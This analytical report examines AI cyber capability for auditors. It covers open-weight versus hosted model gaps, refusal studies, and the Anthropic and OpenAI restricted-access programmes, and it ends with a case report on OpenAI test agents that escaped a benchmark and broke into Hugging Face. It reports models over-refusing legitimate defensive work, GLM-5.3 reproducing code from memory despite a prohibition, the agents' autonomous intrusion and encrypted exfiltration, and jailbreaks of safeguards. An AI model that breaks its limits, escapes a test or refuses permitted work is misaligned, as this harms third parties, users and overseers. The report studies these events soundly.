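A lag in months can be converted into a difference in the work a model can do. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete, measured by how long it would take a human expert, doubles every *D* months. In *L* months it grows by a factor of

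2^(*L*/*D*)

so a model that is *L* months behind can manage tasks shorter by that factor. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, estimated in February 2026, and an earlier estimate of 8 months from November 2025. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives 5.7 months for models released since 2024.

| Doubling time | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 7 months |
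|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 5.7 months | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, Lee and Barry's lag of six to seven months means that when the best hosted model can handle a ten-hour task, the best open-weight model can handle one of about three and a half to four hours. Splitting a long task into shorter ones might close some of this gap, but weaker models also lack the skill to plan a long attack.

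The true factor may be larger. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of its trends, but did not know whether this was the start of a faster trend. If the doubling time fell to three months, a lag of six to seven months would mean a factor of four to five. The formula also assumes steady growth, but hosted models sometimes improve in jumps, and after a jump the gap stays large until an open-weight developer matches it.

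Giving a model more tokens for each task can improve results as much as using a newer model. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. This 3.4-fold increase is larger than any factor in the table and equivalent to about ten months of progress, if task length doubles every 5.7 months.

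Open-weight models have the advantage of being cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and an auditor who runs a model on rented machines may pay more. Extra tokens don't always help. GLM-5.2 stalled on "The Last Ones" even though AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run.

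How much the lag matters also depends on which attackers the audit covers. An auditor can use freely available models to test whether a company could withstand criminals who use the same models. But a test with an open-weight model could make the company look safer than it is against a government or its own next model. The National Cyber Security Centre expects today's closed-model capabilities to reach open-weight models in 2027, so a company that passes a test with this year's open-weight model may not pass with next year's.

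### Refusals in a student defence contest

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied how often models refuse legitimate defenders. It used 2,390 single requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. It counted every refusal as a mistake because all the requests came from the defending side of a sanctioned event.

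They examined three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 6.6%.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With a term such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" | 30.5% |
| Without such a term | 11.2% |
| Stating authorisation, such as being on the defending team | 21.8% |
| Not stating authorisation | 11.6% |
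| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused most often on tasks that require defenders to discuss attacks. They did not refuse to read logs, but they often refused to examine malicious code or check a system for weaknesses. An auditor's work would include all of these tasks.

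The researchers also tested whether particular words triggered the refusals. They trained one classifier to predict refusals from the overall meaning of a request, and another from the presence of attack terms and statements of authorisation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier based on meaning scored 0.827 and the one based on terms scored 0.572. The models therefore seem to have learned to refuse a broad range of dangerous-sounding subjects, which includes legitimate defensive work.

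Models refused more often when users said they were authorised, the opposite of what an honest auditor would expect. Campbell and colleagues suggest that these statements may mark a request as sensitive, or resemble the false claims that attackers make. A comparison on the same tasks suggested that the statements caused part of the difference. But the paper does not report repeating the requests unchanged, so chance variation could account for some of it.

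It is understandable that the models treat claims of authorisation as suspicious, because anyone can make one and a model that sees only the text can't verify it. Campbell and colleagues reply that authorisation in real security work is explicit, auditable and tied to a person's role. That supports letting providers verify users outside the conversation, as restricted-access programmes do.

The most striking number in the study has very little behind it. When a request contained both an attack term and a statement of authorisation, the models refused 50% of the time, compared with 28.7% for attack terms alone. The paper doesn't say how many such requests there were, but the percentages allow an estimate. If *x* is the share of requests with an attack term, then

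30.5*x* + 11.2(1 − *x*) = 12.2

which makes *x* about 5%, or roughly 120 requests. The same calculation within that group gives about ten that also stated authorisation. The 50% is then about five refusals out of ten, and the true rate could easily be 20% or 80%. The overall effect of stating authorisation is better supported, with around 130 requests behind it.

The method of counting refusals probably also made them look more common than they were. A program searched each answer for phrases typical of refusals, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about a suspicious file might well contain. When three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, they found refusals in 35%, while the program found them in 50%. Campbell and colleagues therefore describe their rates as upper bounds. The error may be largest for malware analysis, where good answers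 are most likely to contain such phrases.

It is also unclear how much the refusals hurt the students. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its contest score, but the paper gives no result. A student could reword a request, ask another model or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues worry more about agents that work alone, since an agent may fail but report the task as finished.

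A refusal rate that barely affects someone asking single questions could stop most long investigations. Suppose an agent has to complete 32 steps, as in "The Last Ones", and each step has an independent 5% chance of a refusal that ends the attempt. The agent's chance of finishing without a refusal is 0.95^32, or about 19%. At 2% per step, it is about 52%.

### Refusals in newer models

The open-weight models of 2026 hardly ever refuse security work. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, mostly ones that involved figuring out how a compiled program works.

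Most of the 2026 evidence on hosted models concerns attackers. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. This is evidence that Claude's safeguards stop misuse, but not that they let legitimate users through, since a filter that blocked every security question would also stop every attack. Campbell and colleagues want developers to measure both missed misuse and wrongful refusals, and name a few benchmarks that already count wrongful refusals. The one specific to cybersecurity, CyberSecEval 2, uses synthetic challenges instead of requests from real defenders.

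Wrongful blocking still happened in the summer of 2026, as METR's trouble with OpenAI's cyber classifiers showed, but this single case doesn't show how often. The blocking came from a filter separate from the model, whereas users of the 2024 models mostly noticed the model itself refusing. A provider can turn off such a filter for one customer without retraining the model, as OpenAI did for METR.

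AISI tested the Astra models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled too, so the 12 successes out of 12 show what a trusted tester can get from the model. An ordinary customer might get much less. Whether the hosted model is still the better choice depends on how much it refuses. If it can complete a share *s* of an auditor's tasks when nothing blocks it, and refuses a share *r* of them regardless of difficulty, it completes *s*(1 − *r*). An open-weight model that refuses nothing and completes a share *t* does better once

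*r* > 1 − *t*/*s*

On CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and GLM-5.3 at most 23%, so GPT-6 Astra would have to refuse more than about 61% of tasks before GLM-5.3 became the better tool. On the Doing Life range, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did about equally well, so almost any refusals by Mythos 5 would make Kimi the better choice. On Zero Energy, Kimi never got in, so no amount of refusal short of a complete block would make it the better choice.

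These break-even points assume the auditor must choose one model. If the audit's confidentiality terms allow both, an auditor could instead use a hosted model until it refuses and an open-weight model for the rest. This would do at least as well as either model alone.

### From a hacking test to an audit

Neither the hacking tests nor the refusal study measures the quality of a whole audit. A cyber range has a known goal, and the tester can see whether the model reached it. An auditor has to decide what to test, judge whether a finding is serious, and explain what the company should do about it.

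Research may resemble auditing more closely than hacking does. Mantell and Stewart describe an experiment in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including data analysis and designing research. The best hosted models did well on clearly defined tasks but poorly on those needing broader judgement, and none reliably met Epoch's standards. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined tasks. If audits are similar, the gap between hosted and open-weight models could be wider in auditing than in the cyber tests, though human experts would still have to do the hardest part with either.

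An auditor also needs a model that obeys limits. A client may allow tests on only some systems, or let the auditor read records but not copy them. Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from reproducing code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. A benchmark that checks only the answers would count those runs as successes. In an audit, an agent that broke a similar rule could damage a live system or breach a contract.

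Success rates also mean different things depending on what the auditor wants to establish. An auditor trying to prove that a company's network can be broken into needs only one success. If Kimi's true success rate on Doing Life is 30% and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success, and AISI put the cost of each successful attack at only about $42. But if the auditor wants to reassure customers that the network is secure, the evidence has to come from the model's failures. Kimi's failures on Zero Energy would have been misleading, because GPT-6.2 Astra broke into that network 12 times.

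## The record of restricted access: who is admitted, on what terms, and who has been cut off

An auditor who wants a leading hosted model to refuse less security work must apply to its provider. OpenAI has let individuals apply since February 2026. Anthropic began in April with about fifty organisations, most of which it chose itself. By October, individuals could apply to use its strongest models with some restrictions lifted. Both companies still generally limit simulated attacks and exploit development to approved organisations.

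Some users have also lost access. In June a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer, and in August a fault at OpenAI removed individual researchers' approval. An auditor in the middle of a job could have lost a tool within hours, though neither company was punishing an auditor for a finding.

### How Anthropic's rules developed

Anthropic called its first restricted-access programme Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Claude Mythos Preview. Participants could use it to search their own software and open-source projects for flaws, examine compiled programs, and carry out penetration tests (simulated attacks on a system). Anthropic committed up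 to $100 million in credits to cover the cost.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the criterion that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

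Few auditors could meet that criterion, because most don't maintain software that millions of people rely on. But Anthropic named "safety testers" among its priorities for later expansion. It also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing had admitted about 200 organisations, at best roughly one in a thousand of those it expected to need the tools.

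Anthropic then released its next model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, while Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block "dual-use" security work, which could serve either attack or defence. Fable 5 passes cybersecurity queries to an older model, according to teiss' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. An approved user therefore gets the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic can grant or withdraw this access without retraining the model.

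In August Anthropic also began to offer Mythos 5 inside products. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly, and that someone who receives only a finished patch or alert can do much less harm with it. Its Claude Security product scans code and returns each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix. The product covers only code the customer owns, so an auditor would have to ask the audited company to run the scan.

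The programme most relevant to auditors is the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic introduced in April for people whose legitimate work its safeguards interrupted. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes one such interruption, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, refused to look for interesting patterns in new settings for git, which programmers use to track changes to code. The error message linked to the program's application form.

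At first the programme had a single level of access and covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6 Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them:

- **Defense Access** covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether reported flaws are real. Individuals can apply for it on any paid plan.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised penetration tests and exploit development, for organisations only, with up to 75 approved users each.
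- **Specialized Access** covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software, with up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews each applicant in collaboration with the US government.

Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. A researcher who could not get a $25-per-million-token model in April could, by the end of the year, apply to use Mythos 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens. This weakens the complaint that Anthropic reserves its best security model for a handful of large companies, though the complaint still applies to offensive work.

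### How OpenAI's rules developed

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from its programmer or from a thief. OpenAI therefore decided to check who was asking. Individuals could verify their identity on a website, and companies could request access for a whole team through their account representative. Automated monitors still looked for suspicious activity, and the rules banned stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

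In April OpenAI began offering a model that refused fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that initial access went only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. A week after the Glasswing announcement, Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

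OpenAI's first published list of participants nevertheless resembled Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 organisations, eight of them banks or investment firms. Five of the 17 (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners. OpenAI separately gave the model to CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute so they could evaluate it, which is closer to an auditor's work.

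OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how models at three levels of access responded when OpenAI asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to run it against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained mainly to refuse less, agreed to that too and broke into a test service. An auditor could have used Trusted Access to confirm that the flaw was real, but would have needed GPT-5.5-Cyber to show that a client's live server was exposed.

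OpenAI renamed the programme Daybreak and in August split it into two tiers, as The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* reported. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and Daybreak Red also permits offensive testing. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and patching flaws, in November. Even organisations with Red approval need further approval to use it.

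OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about which models individuals can use with fewer refusals. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher with Blue approval therefore may not get the performance that AISI saw on Zero Energy with those safeguards disabled.

### The current terms

The table compares the two companies' public rules as they stood in early December 2026.

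| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Defense Access only | Blue only, apart from a few exceptions |
| Identity checks for individuals | Government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie | Identity check, minimum age of 18, paid plan and a physical security key |
| Checks on organisations | Legal name, address and registration number; more evidence for higher tiers | Separate review of the organisation and its planned work |
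| Numbers | About 200 organisations in Glasswing by June; limits of 75 and 25 users per organisation in the top two tiers | 17 organisations named in April |
| Strongest models | Mythos 5.2 in every tier | GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals for Red only; GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval |
| Data retention | Required by default, for 30 days with Mythos; some organisations are exempt | Approval does not include an exemption from retention |
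| Work for clients | Separate approval for each service | No use for customers, but tests on others' systems are allowed with permission |
| After a rejection | Reapply after seven days | A second attempt may be possible; support staff cannot change the decision |
| Testing the provider's own systems | No specific rule | Only with OpenAI's authorisation, as for any system the user does not own |
| Publishing results | No specific rule | No specific rule |

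Neither company guarantees that refusals will stop once a user is approved. Anthropic warns that blocks on permitted work will continue while it refines its safeguards. OpenAI asks users to contact support if it wrongly blocks a defensive request, and to include the error message and a short description of the task but no confidential third-party data.

Both companies' grounds for rejection leave a lot of room for judgement. The October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the nature of an applicant's work, the laws of the country it operates in, the risk that someone could force it to share its access, and whom it ultimately works for. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Almost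 anyone in the industry, including an auditor, could reasonably claim to do that.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also lets it limit, suspend or end a customer's use of its products over a suspected violation. Customers who believe an account was wrongly banned can fill out an appeal form, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification*. Anthropic's own staff then review the ban.

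Applicants to Anthropic's programme also accept terms in an online portal, and those terms may cover publication. The early Glasswing agreements covered it through confidentiality provisions. Anthropic told Techzine that partners had requested these provisions because they feared that sharing sensitive findings would make them targets. In May Anthropic loosened the terms to let partners share findings with other companies, government agencies, journalists and the public, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Lawmakers had raised concerns that limits on disclosure could hinder defenders elsewhere.

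Confidentiality makes sense for a bank that has just found a vulnerability in its own systems, but an auditor needs the right to publish and should get that right in writing before starting.

### Changes that the companies chose

Most changes in access during 2026 were ordinary business or safety decisions. On September 1, OpenAI announced that only a limited group would get the full hacking ability of its new Astra model (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users.

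Security requirements can also cut users off. OpenAI gave individuals until October 1 to register a physical security key or lose their access. Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access from December 15. API keys are the passwords that programs use to connect to a model, so an auditor who runs automated tests with one will have to log in another way. Both rules are meant to prevent a thief who steals an approved user's password from gaining that user's permissions.

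A second auditor can repeat a test only until the provider withdraws the model. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, less than nine months after releasing it.

### The June export-control directive

At 5:21pm Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer to ensure compliance. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

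The letter cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* also attributes the order at least partly to a report that users could get past the safeguards.

Anthropic had four main objections:

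- The technique was narrow. It consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.
- The flaws found in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.
- No developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.
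- The government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the jailbreak, and the government may have known more than it told the company. But if Anthropic described the technique correctly, the government objected to something very close to ordinary defensive work. Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to read code and fix its flaws, and an auditor would want Fable partly for the same purpose.

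Anthropic announced in an undated notice on its Mythos page that the controls had ended and that Mythos 5 was available again to "a set of US organizations", with the government's approval. This happened by August 21, when Anthropic's enterprise customers could run security scans on Mythos 5, so some users waited up to ten weeks. Fable is on general sale again, now as version 5.2.

The shutdown also cut off American users, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic did not explain why it could not keep serving them, but it probably had no reliable way to tell its customers' nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig made the same connection in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advising developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. Anthropic now asks individual applicants for a government ID,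 and a passport shows nationality, so a similar order in future might cut off only foreign users. A British auditor, or a British employee of an American audit firm, would then lose access while American competitors kept it.

An auditor could not have prevented this with a better contract, because Anthropic could not promise to disobey the government. Having an account with a second provider or using Anthropic's older models would have helped, since the order named only two models, both from Anthropic.

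### The August fault at OpenAI

Around August 19, several individuals lost their Daybreak Blue access. One user reported in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, that access had ended without warning after more than a month. OpenAI's support staff confirmed a technical issue and told the user to apply again. The new application was rejected with a message that either OpenAI could not verify the user's identity or the account was ineligible. Support staff said they could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result. Another user exchanged more than 20 messages with an automated support service, which could not explain or change the account's status.

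Five researchers told the news site TechCrunch that they had lost access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI blamed a technical error and told one researcher that the problem was "on our end".

On its help page, OpenAI describes what seems to be the same episode slightly differently, writing that it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected accounts. This suggests that the original identity checks were faulty and that OpenAI deliberately removed approvals it could no longer trust. Some of those users may never have met the requirements. OpenAI apologised and invited the affected users to reapply under its current rules, but did not guarantee approval.

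So the fault was an accident, but OpenAI chose how to deal with it. It left users without access while it checked them again. It could have let them keep their access during the check, at the risk of leaving an unsuitable person with a less restricted model for a few more days. The forum posts don't establish whether any particular person should have passed the new check, but they show that a user who had done nothing wrong could lose access and be unable to find out why.

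The fault affected individual Blue accounts. OpenAI verifies organisations separately, so the fault probably would not have affected an established audit firm, though it might have affected an academic or a freelance researcher.

### Researchers who turned to open-weight models

Security researchers were already complaining about inconsistent models in July, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site. It reported on specialists who legally look for flaws and build exploits to test them. Even after the provider had verified these specialists, they found that the same request might get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next, and a refusal after that.

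Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explained why refusing to help with exploits also hampers defence. A flaw that looks serious in the code may be impossible for an attacker to reach, or may depend on a rare configuration. Researchers usually have to reproduce it to find out, and then attack the repaired version to check that the fix works. Auditors also need to confirm the flaws they find, because the audited company can easily dismiss a report full of unconfirmed ones.

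Some teams switched to open-weight models after a refusal. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, argued that the providers' policies push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models such as the GLM family, which they can download and run without approval.

Paolo Stagno, the chief technology officer of Crowdfense, had a different reason, which was to prevent leaks. His company, which trades in undisclosed software flaws, still used leading hosted models for reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates), but it searched for flaws and built exploits on its own machines so that the material never left them. An unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars, and criminals could use a leaked one before a fix exists. Crowdfense would therefore have kept this work on its own machines even if a hosted model had refused nothing.

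*The safety penalty*, by Cisco Talos, the security research group of a Glasswing partner, argues that open-weight models have closed most of the reasoning gap that once made the restrictions worth accepting. That is plausible for reading logs or explaining code, but less convincing for the hardest attacks, where AISI found a clear difference between the best hosted and open-weight models.

These views come from a few people whose work the safeguards are especially likely to block, so they can't show how many researchers have switched. But they show that some professionals consider open-weight models good enough for paid work and care about confidentiality as well as refusals.

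### Where an auditor fits

Anthropic and OpenAI designed these programmes for people who defend ordinary software, and they suit some of the work of auditing AI companies better than the rest. Investigating a break-in falls within Defense Access and Daybreak Blue, since both cover incident response and malware analysis. An individual could apply for either, and Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days.

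Testing an AI company's defences is harder to arrange, because it requires Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. Anthropic asks a testing firm for evidence such as an industry accreditation or credit in a public register for a recently discovered flaw. A smaller firm without these must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive-security certificates, and supply a client reference or similar proof of recent work. A non-profit that has evaluated AI models for years but never tested an ordinary computer network could lack the certified testers and the proof of recent work. It could hire certified testers or work with an established security firm, but either would add to the cost of the audit. Anthropic aims to make these decisions in two weeks, but high demand has slowed them.

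Auditors also usually work for clients, and both companies treat client work differently from work on an organisation's own systems. Anthropic requires a separate application for each service and asks how the service runs and what customers receive. Customers may see only finished work that the auditor's staff have reviewed, not the model's raw output. This makes it harder for an audited company to use an audit to get around the restrictions, but it also means the company can't check the model's original answers to see whether the auditor misread them.

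OpenAI's rules on client work are harder to interpret. They permit penetration tests with the system owner's authorisation, but limit Daybreak to "approved internal use" and bar its use for customers. An audit firm's employees could plausibly count as internal users when they test a client's network with permission. The firm would still be wise to get OpenAI's written agreement or ask about the partner programme. That programme lets approved security vendors use the models in services for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

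Data retention matters more in an audit of a rival AI developer than in most security work. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days, and its staff may review material that its automated monitors flag. If an auditor used Mythos to examine OpenAI's defences, the monitors might flag the search for ways into OpenAI's network. OpenAI would therefore have good reason to forbid the use of Mythos, leaving the auditor with OpenAI's own models or an open-weight one. Anthropic is preparing an option that stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls, which could solve much of the problem if auditors qualify for it.

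Approval for security work does not cover every test of a model. Anthropic lowers only its cyber safeguards for approved users, so someone checking whether Claude would help to make a biological weapon needs different permission. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers flaws in the company's own internet-facing systems, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays outsiders who find general-purpose jailbreaks. Both schemes invite reports of particular faults, but neither gives outsiders the internal access needed to audit the company.

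Providers can also make individual arrangements with outside assessors, as OpenAI did when it let METR use a model without its cyber classifiers. OpenAI (2026) confirms that some outside cyber evaluations use custom versions with lowered safeguards. In two recent cases, outside testers found that models had acted beyond the test's intended limits. Such incidents give a provider a legitimate reason to supervise assessors closely, but it could also use them as an excuse to turn away unwelcome assessors.

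There is strong evidence that providers and governments restrict access to AI security capability, but much less that these restrictions have made audits worse, because the people who lost access or complained were mostly security researchers and companies defending their own software. An audit organisation approved by both Anthropic and OpenAI could probably have kept working through the June shutdown and the August fault, though perhaps with a weaker model. An individual who relied on one company had no second provider to switch to.

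## A case report: investigating the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's models refused to do much of the analysis of the attack, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. GLM-5.2 was good enough to complete the investigation, but Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents had attacked until OpenAI got in touch.

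Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the Hugging Face intrusion the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems on their own from start to finish (*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*).

### The sequence of events

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on the ExploitGym benchmark, with reduced safeguards, when some of the agents escaped the test environment. The dates below come from Hugging Face's publications and OpenAI's August technical report.

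| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 9–13 | The attack, as Hugging Face reconstructed it |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity in its own research systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI links that activity to the Hugging Face breach |
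| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| July 27 | Hugging Face publishes a detailed technical timeline |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Other accounts differ slightly. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's first contact to July 16. The Decoder reports that the attack lasted two and a half days, while Hugging Face's timeline covers four and a half, including the agents' preparations on other companies' services. The shorter figure fits the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems.

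### What Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and this system flagged the intrusion. Several security tools had produced warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the timeline by the IT company noze.

To find out what the agents had done, the team first sent attack commands, malicious code and other evidence to leading hosted models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. Hugging Face's later timeline identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and stated that they "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The safeguards treated analyzing an exploit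 the same as launching one. The quoted description doesn't include a refusal rate, so it can't be compared with the rates that Campbell and colleagues measured in older models, but malware analysis was among the tasks those models refused most often.

The team then ran a quantised version of GLM-5.2, which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Analysis agents built on the model went through more than 17,000 recorded events. They reconstructed the order of the attack, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. By July 27 the team had recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups.

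The intruding agents had encrypted much of what they sent, and GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of it, according to the part of Hugging Face's timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). A plain search of the logs, without decryption, found only a quarter of the secrets, such as passwords and keys, that the team eventually recovered. A company that stopped there might have left many stolen credentials working.

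Hugging Face estimated, without giving an exact figure, that it did in hours what would usually take days. The estimate seems to cover only the first reconstruction, since the detailed timeline came out eleven days after the disclosure.

The team was also lucky to get some of its evidence. While stopping the attack, it recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside server the agents had been using, and matched them with records from Hugging Face's platform. An investigator without those logs would have had a harder job, whichever AI model they used.

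### How far this counts against the argument

The case is evidence against the sixth step of the argument, the claim that substitutes don't close the gap. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best hosted models in AISI's tests, but it was still good enough for this investigation.

The job suited GLM-5.2 because reading and decoding logs is easier than finding an unknown flaw, and Hugging Face could check many of the results against its own records. The company also has AI specialists and powerful computers. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether a small organisation without expensive servers could do the same. Another replied that "4 sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop machines, would be enough to run GLM-5.2.

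GLM-5.2 also wasn't compared directly with an unrestricted hosted model, such as Opus or Fable without safeguards, which might have finished sooner or found more. The case shows that GLM-5.2 was adequate, which matters most to an auditor, but not how much the refusals hindered the investigation.

The account of the refusals comes from Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in open models. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company's business is built around open-source AI and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had already opposed restrictions on such models. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the safeguards (Reuters story in AsiaOne, 2026).

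Still, the account is believable. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* had reported similar complaints a month earlier. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, said that even a request for secure code could trigger a switch from Fable to a weaker model. The weaker model was an Opus, so Hugging Face may have run into the same safeguards twice.

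Hugging Face took a more moderate position in its disclosure than Delangue did on X. The company wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", while Delangue wrote that all defenders needed more powerful models "without restrictions". Running GLM-5.2 also kept the attack data and stolen credentials on Hugging Face's machines, an advantage unrelated to refusals.

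### The five days before OpenAI identified itself

GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face work out what the agents had done, but not who was running them. In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face said it did not know which model powered the agents. Delangue told Forlini that the company had probably caught the attack before "the initiating humans" became involved, but no human had ordered an attack.

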